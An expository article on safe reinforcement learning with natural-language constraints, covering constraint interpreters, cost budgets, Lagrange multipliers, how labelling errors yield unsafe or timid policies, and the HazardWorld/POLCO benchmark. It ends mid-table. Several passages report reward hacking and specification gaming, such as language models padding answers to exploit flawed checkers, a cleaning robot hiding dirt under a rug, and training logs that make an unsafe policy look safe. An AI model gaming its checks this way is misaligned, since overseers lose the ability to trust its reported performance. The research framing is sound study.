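# When a Constraint Interpreter Misidentifies Hazards: Errors in Turning Written Prohibitions into Costs for Reinforcement Learning

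## How a written prohibition becomes a cost that an agent learns to avoid

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, or an observation if it can see only part of the state. It picks an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. An episode is a run of steps from start to finish. The agent's policy is its mapping from states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The designer has to score attempts at the task but does not have to demonstrate it.

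*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot that should not knock over the television, even if the television stands on the best route through the room. People state such rules in ordinary sentences, but training requires a number at every step. A constraint interpreter is a module that supplies this number. It takes the written rule and an observation and outputs which states or actions break the rule, and the agent trains on that output whether or not it is correct.

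### Reward, cost and budget

The obvious way to teach a prohibition is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a designer cannot check before training whether a given penalty matches the safety requirement. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Yang and colleagues also mention this second outcome, in which the agent does not move. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a suite of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, which makes reckless driving profitable if the pay is high enough.

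Researchers therefore usually keep the prohibition apart from the reward, in a framework called the constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) It adds two things to the ordinary problem: a cost, which is a second number that arrives at each step, and a budget, which is the amount of cost that the rule allows in an episode. The agent's problem is then

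$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, d is the budget, and 𝔼 is the average over many episodes. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward per episode among all policies whose total cost per episode averages no more than d. Many papers also shrink later terms by a discount factor, but this doesn't affect anything below. In Safety Gym, the cost is by default 1 when the agent does the unsafe thing and 0 otherwise, so the total is a count of violations.

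The budget d limits the average cost per episode. With d = 1, a policy that breaks the rule four times in every fourth episode, and never in the others, satisfies the constraint. With d = 0, practically every episode must be free of violations, because costs are never negative. Once the average is below the budget, reducing it further does not benefit the agent. Ray and colleagues consider this an advantage of the framework, since a safety requirement usually has a level beyond which less cost no longer makes the system usefully safer.

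### From a hand-written cost to a predicted one

In most of this research an engineer writes the cost function by hand. Yang and colleagues, whose benchmark HazardWorld supplies many of the written rules in this literature, show what that involves for the sentence "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". The hand-written equivalent is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\,s_t \in \text{lava}\,]\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,\text{no earlier state} \in \text{water}\,] = 0 .$$

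Each bracketed term equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 at exactly the steps where the agent stands on lava and has not yet stood on water. The sum counts those steps, and the equation requires the count to be zero.

Writing such formulas takes expertise, and Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add in *From Text to Trajectory* that a formula made for one setting seldom works for a new task with a similar rule. Writing them also takes complete knowledge of the surroundings. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* that to write a cost function for "keep away from anything that could damage you", the engineer must know every harmful object in advance, because any object missing from the list carries no cost.

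Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that if a badly designed cost function produces an unsafe agent, then constraints merely relocate the problem of getting an agent to behave as its users intend. Ray and colleagues take this criticism seriously, but reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They conjecture that learned costs will transfer better between tasks, because a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. A constraint interpreter is one way to learn a cost, so the engineer doesn't have to write the formula. The criticism still applies, because a learned cost can be wrong as easily as a hand-written one and is harder to inspect.

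Two quantities now need separate names. The true cost is positive exactly when the agent breaks the rule as its author meant it. The predicted cost, written ĉ, is the interpreter's estimate of the true cost. Lou and colleagues describe the ideal interpreter as a function that turns each sentence into its own cost function, which in turn assigns 0 or 1 to every pair of state and action. The budget may also have to come from the sentence, in which case it too is an estimate, d̂. The agent's problem becomes

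$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \hat{c}_t\Big] \le \hat{d} .$$

The true cost does not appear in this second problem, so an algorithm can solve it perfectly and still return a policy that breaks the rule. The same substitution also occurs without written rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) puts a learned cost in the same place in the formula.

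### Four steps at which an interpreter can err

To turn a sentence into the right costs, an interpreter must determine four things, and it can get each one wrong separately. Most of the misreadings below start from sentences that crowd workers wrote for HazardWorld.

1. **Which thing the rule names.** One worker permits touching the water first and then continues, "the lava is dangerous so do not touch it after". An interpreter that attaches "it" to the water will mark the water and leave the lava unmarked.
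2. **Where that thing is in the observation.** Suppose the interpreter correctly picks out lava but marks the cell one column to the left of it. The lava now carries no cost, and a harmless cell does. Rules about distance make this step harder. "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them" covers thirteen cells for a single water cell on an open grid, if a step is a move up, down, left or right. An interpreter that marks only the water has found one of the thirteen.
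3. **Under what condition or history the rule forbids it.** If the interpreter takes "before visiting the water" as "after visiting the water", every mark it puts on the lava is wrong. The lava looks free while the rule forbids it and forbidden once the rule permits it.
4. **How often the rule allows it.** "Avoid lava since you can only walk on it once" allows one visit. An interpreter that stops at "avoid lava" will set the budget to zero.

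The first two steps, finding the right word for an object and finding the object itself, require different skills. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), treats them separately, noting that models which learn to match images with captions improve the link between words and pictures but don't determine how accurately a robot will locate the object.

Rules that depend on history are difficult in a different way. Entering the same lava cell breaks the rule at step 3 but not at step 9 if the agent has crossed water in between. The cell looks the same both times, so a single observation isn't enough to identify a violation. For rules of this type, Yang and colleagues give their interpreter a memory of visited states. Dong and colleagues, whose examples include a rule against driving after drinking wine, use the whole trajectory so far as an input to the cost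 function.

A mistake about the count is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on the cost map, which shows the predicted cost of each place or state, for example as a grid with the forbidden cells marked 1. Every cell can be right even when the budget is wrong. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) shows how much reward a tight budget can take away. On one simulated task, in which a robot drives to a series of goals past hazards, the average return was 22.83 with a budget of 25 and 6.62 with a budget of 10. The experiments used no interpreter, and both budgets were deliberate, but an interpreter that misread 25 as 10 would set the agent the harder of these two problems.

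Some written prohibitions don't make clear when a cost applies. Yang and colleagues list "Do not touch the water or water will become risky" among the rules that take effect only after some event, which presumably means the first touch incurs no cost, although the sentence sounds like a flat ban. They had a record of the intended meaning because they told each worker which block was dangerous, and under what conditions, before the worker wrote the rule. Outside a benchmark there is usually no such record, and only the person who wrote the rule can supply the true cost.

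### Counting the errors

A wrong count changes only the budget. A mistake about the object, its place or the condition shows up on the cost map, as missed hazards, false alarms or both. A missed hazard is a state that breaks the rule but receives no cost. A false alarm is a permitted state that receives one. Suppose somebody checks an interpreter on 100 states, 10 of which really break the rule (the numbers are invented):

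| | Breaks the rule | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpreter assigns a cost** | 8 | 4 (false alarms) |
| **Interpreter assigns no cost** | 2 (missed hazards) | 86 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the interpreter flags, here 8 out of 10 (80%), and it falls when the interpreter misses hazards. Precision is the share of flagged states that are real violations, here 8 out of 12 (about 67%), and false alarms lower it.

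Accuracy, the share of all states that the interpreter judges correctly, is a poor guide. It is 94% here, but an interpreter that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same states with a recall of zero. Hazards are often rare, so accuracy mostly measures how well the interpreter handles safe states. It also counts both kinds of error equally, although their effects differ: a missed hazard can lead to a policy that breaks the rule with no violation recorded, while a false alarm can lead to one that gives up reward unnecessarily. Recall and precision are limited too, because they describe only the states somebody chose to check. The trained agent's policy determines which states it visits, so two missed hazards matter far more on the shortest route than in an out-of-the-way corner.

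### The multiplier

The most common way to keep cost within the budget is to let the car's fine for collisions change during training instead of fixing it in advance. The designer picks an acceptable number of collisions, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car stays within that limit. The adjustable fine is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the agent trains to maximise total reward minus λ times total cost. *SGPC* (2026) lists several algorithms that add a multiplier to a standard learning method, including PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag.

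Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ. The documentation of the software library OmniSafe, OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, gives the update as

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d),\ 0\big),$$

where J_C is the average cost per episode under the current policy and η is a small step size. Take a budget of 1, a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier of 2. If the policy averages 4 units of cost, the multiplier rises by 0.1 × 3 to 2.3. If the next policy averages 0.5, it falls by 0.05 to 2.25. The floor at zero prevents the fine from turning into a bonus. With a budget of zero the multiplier can never fall, since cost cannot be below zero; it climbs as long as any cost is coming in and then stays where it is.

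Apart from the floor, the multiplier is a running total of how far past costs exceeded the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this by writing the update out as a sum. Because the multiplier depends on past violations, it reacts late. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) plots a run with a simulated four-legged robot in which the cost and the multiplier swung up and down throughout training. The paper proposes an update that also responds to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is changing.

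Neither update guarantees that the final policy keeps to its budget, even when the costs are correct. Using the simulator's own costs on the goal task with a budget of 10, Spoor and colleagues measured an average cost of 9.06 with the simple update and 27.47 with Stooke and colleagues' update. An agent trained through an interpreter can therefore break its rule even when the interpreter makes no mistakes, so a fair test needs a comparison agent trained on the true cost.

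Lou and colleagues use the simple update, except that J_C is the total cost predicted by the interpreter. Their multiplier rises when this total exceeds the budget and falls when it is below it, regardless of what the agent actually stepped on.

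## How one wrong label produces an unsafe or a timid policy

Suppose an agent must cross a small grid under the rule "do not walk on lava", with a budget of zero. It has three options. A short route over one lava tile returns 6, a long route over clear ground returns 2, and stopping returns 0. The multiplier λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 for each unit of predicted cost in an episode. For simplicity, assume the agent always takes the option with the highest current score, which is the return minus λ times the predicted cost. A real learner explores and shifts gradually, so its numbers would be less tidy.

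### One grid, three sets of labels

If the interpreter labels every tile correctly, the short route scores 6 − λ and the long route scores 2. The agent crosses the lava at first, and each crossing adds 0.1 to λ. After about 40 episodes, λ passes 4 and the long route scores higher, so the agent takes it from then on.

If the interpreter misses the lava tile, the short route scores 6 whatever the value of λ, and λ stays at 0 because the interpreter never predicts a cost. The agent crosses lava in every episode, with a logged cost of 0.

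Suppose instead that the interpreter flags the lava correctly but also flags one harmless tile on the long route. The routes now score 6 − λ and 2 − λ. A higher λ lowers both equally, so no value of λ makes the long route better. The agent keeps crossing real lava until λ passes 6, after about 60 episodes, and then stops altogether. The false alarm therefore adds about 20 real violations and keeps the agent from completing its task.

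| Labels | Lava crossings | Final policy | Final return | Final logged cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 40 | long route | 2 | 0 |
| Lava missed | every episode | short route | 6 | 0 |
| False alarm on the long route | about 60 | stops | 0 | 0 |

A false alarm can also help, depending on where it falls. If the wrongly flagged tile is on the short route, beside the lava, each crossing has a predicted cost of 2. λ rises by 0.2 per episode and only has to exceed 2, so the agent abandons the crossing after about 10 episodes instead of 40. An interpreter that marks hazards as slightly larger than they are makes this kind of mistake, which does no harm as long as no permitted route runs along the edge.

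Counting the real lava crossings and using that count to update the multiplier won't fix the policy while the label still misses the lava. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives a small example. The budget is zero and the agent acts once. A safe action has reward 0, an unsafe one has reward 1 and a true cost of 1, and the learned cost is 0 for both. The multiplier λ climbs without limit, but the unsafe action still scores 1 − λ × 0 = 1, so the agent still prefers it. The real count would, however, alert the designer to the problem.

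### True cost minus predicted cost

The example is a case of a general relation. If the true cost c and the predicted cost ĉ of a step are each 0 or 1, then

$$c - \hat{c} \;=\; c\,(1-\hat{c}) \;-\; (1-c)\,\hat{c}.$$

The product c(1 − ĉ) equals 1 only at a missed hazard, and (1 − c)ĉ equals 1 only at a false alarm. Adding up the steps of an episode and averaging over episodes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \hat{c}_t\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{missed hazards}] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{false alarms}].$$

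If the budget is zero, a policy that stays within it never enters a flagged state. It therefore encounters no false alarms, and its true cost equals the number of missed hazards on its path. With a larger budget, the two kinds of error can cancel. If an episode has three missed hazards and three false alarms, the total predicted cost is exactly right even though the interpreter mislabeled six steps.

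These averages are taken over the states that the learned policy visits, not over a test set. An interpreter that finds 49 of 50 lava tiles has a recall of 98%, but its recall on the hazards the agent meets is zero if the agent's usual route crosses only the missed tile.

The errors on the policy's own path can be measured if the true cost is available. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) does this for FOCAL, a method that learns from recorded data and uses a learned hazard critic to judge which actions are safe. Each step is labelled in hindsight by the highest cost in the rest of the episode. Measured against those labels, the critic classified a non-negligible fraction of unsafe actions as safe. That fraction doesn't reflect the critic's errors alone, because a step can also be labelled unsafe as a result of what the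 policy does afterwards.

Shmueli and Shperberg prove a broader version of the relation for agents that train inside a world model, a learned simulator of their surroundings. For these agents, the gap between real and predicted cost is the sum of the error in the current step's cost and the error in forecasting what happens next. The forecasting error counts only through its effect on later cost. Both errors are averaged over the states that the real system visits. An agent that trains in the real environment, like the one on the lava grid, doesn't rely on a forecast, so the gap comes only from the labelling error.

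They also found that in 17 of 18 runs the model predicted less cost than the agents incurred, by about a third in the two main settings. This is good evidence that the model underestimates cost under a trained policy, but weak evidence about labels, because in the simulated battle they examined most closely, the part of the model that predicts cost was off by less than 1% of the real cost. Most of the shortfall must have come from elsewhere.

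### How optimisation finds the misses

One reason to expect predicted cost to run low is that the agent chooses its route by its score, and a miss raises the score. Take a grid with 20 shortcuts, each over its own lava tile, and an interpreter that misses each tile independently 2% of the time. The chance that at least one shortcut looks clear is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33 .$$

An agent that picked a shortcut at random would step on a missed tile 2% of the time, but one that maximises its score will keep choosing a missed tile once it finds one while exploring. A return of 6 at no predicted cost is better than any other option. In about a third of such grids, an interpreter with 98% recall can therefore produce a policy that breaks the rule in every episode.

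False alarms do less harm when the agent has several routes to choose from. If each tile on a clear 20-tile route has a 2% chance of being falsely flagged, the route has a 33% chance of containing at least one false flag, and longer detours are more likely to contain one. But if the grid has five separate clear routes of this length, the agent can take any that remains unflagged, and the chance that all five contain a flag is about 0.4%. A single missed hazard can make the policy unsafe, whereas the agent gives up only when false alarms affect every permitted route worth taking.

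So far each tile has kept its label throughout training, so the agent never learns to avoid lava that the interpreter misses. Errors that varied randomly from visit to visit would do much less damage, because they would only delay this learning. If the interpreter overlooks the lava on a random half of the crossings, the predicted cost of a crossing averages 0.5. The multiplier then rises by 0.05 per episode and has to pass 8, so the agent takes the long route after about 160 episodes instead of 40. With random misses on 2% of crossings, it takes about 42 episodes.

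Research on language models shows the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training in which an automatic checker rewards a model's answers and sometimes misjudges them. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though in some training set-ups they also lowered final accuracy. Errors that the model could learn to trigger were far worse. In a controlled test by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

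Selection also acts on the estimates of future cost that most of these algorithms learn alongside the policy. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 1, and each estimate is 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal chance. The estimates are right on average, but an algorithm that tries to reduce cost picks the lower one, which averages 0.75. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the estimates of two established algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 real episodes and found them consistently too low in several environments. The environment supplied the costs in those tests, so this bias arises even when every label is right, and an interpreter's missed hazards would add to it. They add that overestimates in dangerous regions can be useful, as the extra flag beside the lava was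 in the earlier example.

The 33% figure assumes that misses are independent, and an interpreter's misses often aren't. If it reads "lava" as "water", it misses every lava tile and flags every water tile. If an interpreter misreads 2% of rules in this way and handles the rest perfectly, its recall over many rules is still about 98%, and the chance of an open shortcut in a given grid falls from 33% to 2%. But when it misreads someone's rule, all 20 shortcuts look clear to the agent, as do those in every other grid where the same sentence applies. The interpreter also wrongly forbids water, which gives the agent another reason to avoid the long route if that route crosses a stream. Average recall doesn't distinguish this interpreter from one with scattered misses, so a tester would have to compute recall separately for each rule.

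A second opinion is also less useful when it shares the first one's errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, were wrong on the same cases so often that they were only as useful as about two independent votes.

### What the training log shows

A typical log records the return, the predicted cost and the multiplier. In the missed-lava run, these are 6, 0 and 0 in every episode, the same as if the short route had no lava.

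The log can even make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose the grid has a second shortcut, which returns 5 and also crosses lava, and the interpreter flags the lava on the first shortcut but misses it on the second. The agent takes the first shortcut until λ passes 1, after about 10 episodes, and then switches permanently to the second. The logged cost drops from 1 to 0, the multiplier levels off, and the return falls from 6 to 5. A designer would reasonably conclude that the agent had learned to avoid lava with only a small loss of return.

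*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows that an agent's measured reward can be the same whether or not it does its task. A cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counted covered dirt as clean floor. An agent trained on the sensor reading ended with a reading of 23 and delivered nothing to the bin. Osei then trained another agent with a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it. That agent delivered two pieces, and its sensor reading was also 23. The penalty worked because Osei had built the loophole and so knew what to penalise, which the user of a constraint interpreter usually doesn't know.

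A miss can be detected only by comparing the prediction with something outside it. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly concludes that a plan satisfying a learned simulator's own cost condition does not prove that the simulator predicted the real cost correctly. Lou and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no true cost during training or evaluation. That helps when nobody can supply the true cost, but it also means that a miss cannot be detected from the numbers the method produces.

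False alarms are easier to notice because they reduce the return. In the lava grid, the agent stands still, the return falls from 6 to 0, and the multiplier ends at 6. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* reports an equally obvious failure, caused by an excessive multiplier rather than a wrong label. In a battle of eight soldiers against eight, the team won 97% of the time when cost and reward had equal weight. When cost weighed five times as much as reward, the team avoided combat and never won.

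Errors in a safety signal can also make a policy timid, even when the signal's weight stays the same. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that steers towards a goal using estimates of its distance from forbidden regions. With exact distances, it reached the goal safely. It stopped short when the experimenters added random noise to the distances, or when the distances came from a network trained on only half of the workspace. In both cases it was avoiding unsafe regions that did not exist. The noise was as likely to make a place look safer as more dangerous, but it still made the planner timid, presumably because a false alarm at any step can rule out a whole plan.

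Lost reward can point to a wrong label only if the designer knows how much reward was available. If the grid had a third route that returned 1, the agent with the flagged long route would take it. A return of 1 would look ordinary unless the designer knew that 2 was possible. Even a return of 0 does not prove that a label is wrong, since some rules leave no permitted way to do the task.

Looking at cost alone can make a timid policy seem safe. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a simulated driving experiment in which a new method reduced the share of episodes with very high cost from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the new method's episodes combined zero cost with a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the standard method, so part of the improvement may have come from cars that did less.

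### Evidence from false rewards

Most experiments on how learners exploit scoring errors concern rewards, but they bear on costs too. A lava crossing scores 6 − λ with correct labels and 6 with a missed label, so the miss has the same effect as a bonus of λ for breaking the rule. The bonus grows whenever other, correctly flagged hazards raise λ, which is why the agent with two shortcuts preferred the one with the missed lava. A false alarm has the same effect as withholding a reward of λ that the agent should have received. The terms are therefore reversed between rewards and costs, and a false positive reward corresponds to a false negative (a missed hazard) in the interpreter.

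*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that follow written instructions in video games. A vision-language model, which scores how well images match a sentence, rewarded an agent when its behaviour seemed to fit the current instruction. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to fetch a key and leave the room, the model rewarded the agent even for falling off cliffs. Across three games, agents with these rewards did worse than agents that received only a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

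To isolate the cause, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with simulated rewards of known quality in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and found that false instruction rewards were worse than none. In four of the set-ups they compared, the agent received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. With that bonus alone, it always learned to reach the exit, as it did when perfect instruction rewards were added. The success rate fell to 73.3% when the simulation gave small rewards for merely coming near each target. It fell to 16.7% when the simulation rewarded instructions carried out in the wrong order, because the agent kept walking towards the final door without having fetched the key.

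On Crafter, a survival game, about 98% of the rewards that the reward models gave on held-out examples were correct, yet agents trained with them scored 9.4 and 10.8, against 16.8 for the same algorithm without them. False rewards do not explain the whole gap, because the fixed list of instructions also suited the game badly and did not cover zombie attacks. Huang and colleagues describe a feedback loop that would explain such results, in which a false reward draws the agent towards states where it may collect more false rewards. Their experiments measured slow or failed learning, not broken safety rules.

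Findings differ across other studies about which error is worse. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, cite an experiment on school mathematics problems in which withheld rewards did more damage than false ones. The errors in that experiment were random, so the model could not learn to exploit them. Their own experiment used errors that a model could exploit. They trained a language model to explain why an access policy allows or blocks a request, and an exact checker also scored every answer without affecting the training. One flawed checker gave full credit to any list of reasons that was enough to settle the decision, even if most of the reasons were irrelevant. The model learned to pad its lists, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Its score from the flawed checker reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.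 Models trained on the exact checker instead rose to 0.871 on average. The size of the damage varied a good deal in repeat runs, but its direction was the same in all ten.

An error rate measured before training may also change during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied a weak checker that graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Near the start of training, a panel of reference judges would have refused about 39% of the credit under study. By the end, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points because the model had changed what it wrote, while the checker and criteria stayed the same.

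## HazardWorld: an interpreter that marks forbidden cells on a grid

One way to use a written prohibition is to train a checker to identify whether a trajectory has broken the rule, and to subtract reward when it finds a violation. *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach, according to Yang and colleagues.

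If the penalty is fixed, a false alarm can do more harm than it did on the earlier lava grid. Suppose every flagged trajectory on that grid loses 5 points. With a correct checker, the short route over lava is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so the agent takes the long route, which is worth 2. If the checker also flags the long route, that route is worth 2 − 5 = −3. Stopping is worth 0, so crossing the lava becomes the best option, and the agent does it in every episode. With a multiplier, the penalty would have kept rising until the agent stopped.

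A fixed penalty can also make an agent overly cautious. Yang and colleagues trained one version of their agent with a penalty of 1 per violation. Under rules that allowed no violations, it earned an average of 0.3 points out of a possible 6, while the version that kept cost separate from reward, called POLCO (Policy Optimization with Language Constraints), earned 5.0. POLCO's constraint interpreter produces a cost map and a budget, and a separate policy network chooses the actions. Yang and colleagues first described POLCO in 2020, then again in 2021 with an added robot task. The two papers report different things, so the year matters for some of the figures below.

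### The benchmark

The grid form of HazardWorld has 13 by 13 cells, including the walls, with lava, water and grass scattered at random. The agent collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and observes only a 7 by 7 block of its surroundings. In the robot form, built on Safety Gym, a simulated robot drives to a goal past five kinds of object, some of which move. The robot observes a list of 109 numbers, including its position, speed and distance from nearby objects.

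Crowd workers wrote 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. The rules are of three types:

- **Budgetary** rules limit the number of visits to a kind of cell, as in "You can get in lava, but only once." On the grid the limit runs from 0 to 5.
- **Relational** rules set a minimum distance, as in "Always stay 1 step away from lava".
- **Sequential** rules take effect after some event, as in "Water will trigger grass to become dangerous."

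The boundaries between these types are not always clear. Yang and colleagues class "Avoid lava since you can only walk on it once" as sequential, although it permits the same behaviour as the budgetary example. Treated as sequential, the rule needs a cost map that stays blank until the first visit and then marks all the lava, with a budget of zero, while treated as budgetary it needs a map that marks the lava from the start, with a budget of one. The 2020 version of POLCO has a separate interpreter for each type, so somebody has to classify the rule before an interpreter can process it. Misclassifying a rule would add to the errors that Yang and colleagues measured.

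The agent trains on 787 of the rules, using 10,000 random maps. The test uses the other 197 rules on 5,000 new maps. In the 2021 version, the test also changes the task by making the key worth −3, so the agent has to learn to avoid it. The policy keeps learning during the test, but the interpreter stays fixed and the simulator supplies no costs, so further training cannot correct the interpreter if it misreads a new sentence.

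Many of these maps are a weak test of whether the agent understood the rule. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026), which adapts HazardWorld for language-model agents, notes that random placement on large grids often yields maps where the rule never affects the best route. Missing a hazard on such a map does no harm, so averaging over random maps understates the harm on maps where the rule matters. The adapted benchmark puts the agent, ball, box and key in a chain and lets the experimenter increase hazard density.

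### From a sentence to a cost map and a budget

The interpreter for the grid works in four steps:

1. An LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a sentence word by word while keeping a running summary, compresses the rule into five numbers.
2. Three numbers describe each of the 49 visible cells. The interpreter attaches the same five numbers for the rule to every cell, which makes eight numbers per cell.
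3. Further layers, some of which combine each cell with its neighbours, turn these into 49 probabilities, one for each cell being forbidden. This grid is the predicted cost map, which Yang and colleagues call a constraint mask.
4. A second LSTM processes the sentence alone and outputs the predicted budget, a single number.

For sequential rules, the interpreter uses a third LSTM to remember visited states. Yang and colleagues show an example in which the map is almost blank until the agent steps on grass, after which the map marks the forbidden cells.

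The policy network receives the observation, the cost map and the predicted budget rounded down to a whole number. It also receives a second grid, in which every forbidden cell holds the number of violations so far minus the budget, and all other cells hold 0. With a budget of 2, the forbidden cells start at −2 and reach 0 after two violations. If a rule allows no visits, the second grid is therefore all zeros until the first violation, and only the cost map marks the forbidden cells before then.

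### Training on a random walker's data

Yang and colleagues train the interpreter before the policy. They let an agent take random actions in 5,000 episodes of 200 steps and pair each observation with the true cost map and the true budget. The interpreter therefore learns from ground-truth labels, and the 2021 version names training without them as future work. For a single observation, the training error on the cost map is

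$$L = -\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\Big[m_{ij}\log \hat m_{ij} + (1-m_{ij})\log(1-\hat m_{ij})\Big],$$

where m is 1 for a forbidden cell and 0 for any other, and m̂ is the predicted probability that the cell is forbidden. This quantity is called binary cross-entropy. A forbidden cell with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. A harmless cell with a probability of 0.9 also adds 2.3, so the formula penalises a missed hazard and an equally confident false alarm by the same amount. It also gives a cell in the corner of the view the same weight as the cell the agent is about to enter. The budget has its own training error, the square of the difference between the predicted and the true number.

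The random walker behaves differently from the agent that will later rely on the interpreter. It earned 1.2 points on average, so it seldom collected all three objects. The difference probably matters little for budgetary rules, because 7 by 7 patches of a random map look much alike. It could matter more for sequential rules, because a random walker may cross the trigger many times, whereas a trained agent may touch it once on the way to the key. The interpreter then has to recognise that single visit many steps later. The size of this effect is unknown, because Yang and colleagues also tested the interpreter on data from a random policy.

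Collecting the data is harmless in a simulator but would be unsafe on a physical robot. On the test maps for budgetary rules, the random walker stepped on forbidden cells 17.8 times per episode. At that rate, 5,000 episodes would contain about 89,000 violations.

Once the interpreter is ready, projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) trains the policy without a multiplier. Each round first changes the policy to increase reward and then moves it to the closest policy whose estimated cost is within the budget. Yang and colleagues (2021) state that these costs come from the interpreter and that the true cost is not used. If the interpreter predicts no cost, the second step therefore has nothing to correct. They do not train the interpreter and the policy together because the policy might then adapt to inaccurate maps and budgets, which they saw happen in their experiments.

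### How one error spreads

When POLCO's interpreter misses a hazardous cell, the cost map given to the policy doesn't mark it, training assigns no cost to entering it, and the running count of violations doesn't rise when the agent steps on it. Suppose the rule allows two steps on lava and the agent crosses five lava cells, three of which the interpreter misses. The count stands at 2, which is within the limit, although the agent has exceeded it by three. If the interpreter misses all the lava, the count stays at 0. A false alarm raises the count when the agent steps on harmless ground, and the agent may then avoid lava that it was still allowed to cross.

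With sequential rules, one mistake can last for the rest of the episode. If the interpreter misses the agent touching water, it leaves all the grass unmarked from then on. Dong and colleagues tested their later system on the same grid and found that its detector became slightly less accurate once trajectories passed a certain length.

Some wordings make the budget easy to misread. "Touch water fewer than once" means never, but an interpreter that relies on the word "once" will allow one visit. It is worse to misread "You cannot step on the lava block at all" as a rule that allows five visits, because the agent can then step on lava five times per episode without its records showing a violation.

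Rounding the predicted budget down means that small errors can make it too strict but not too loose. A prediction of 0.9 for a rule that allows no visits becomes 0, which is correct, but a prediction of 2.9 for a rule that allows three becomes 2, one fewer than the rule allows. An overestimate of one visit or more still leaves the budget too high.

In the robot task, the interpreter predicts which kind of object the rule forbids instead of drawing a cost map, and the policy receives a code for that kind. One wrong prediction therefore marks every forbidden object as allowed and every object of some harmless kind as forbidden. The workers' descriptions can be ambiguous enough to allow this mistake. "Do not enter the blue square" might refer to the dark blue puddles, which the benchmark calls hazards, or to the teal cubes, which it calls vases. Yang and colleagues list no input that would give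 the policy the distance a relational rule requires it to keep.

When several rules apply at once, POLCO adds their cost maps together, so their false alarms accumulate too. Suppose each map wrongly flags 4% of harmless cells, independently of the others. Three rules together then flag about 11.5% of the cells that all three permit. The chance that a detour of ten such cells has no false flags falls from 66% with one rule to 29% with three. The policy also trained with one rule at a time, so its training did not include maps with so many flagged cells. Even so, when Yang and colleagues tested POLCO with several rules, it earned more reward and broke the rules less than the comparison agents.

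### The interpreter's measured errors

Only the 2020 version reports the interpreter's accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested it on unseen rules and compared it with a simple baseline. The baseline guesses the forbidden kind of cell from how often each word in the rule occurred with that kind in the training data.

| | Budgetary | Relational | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells judged correctly | 96.06% | 81.46% | 91.84% |
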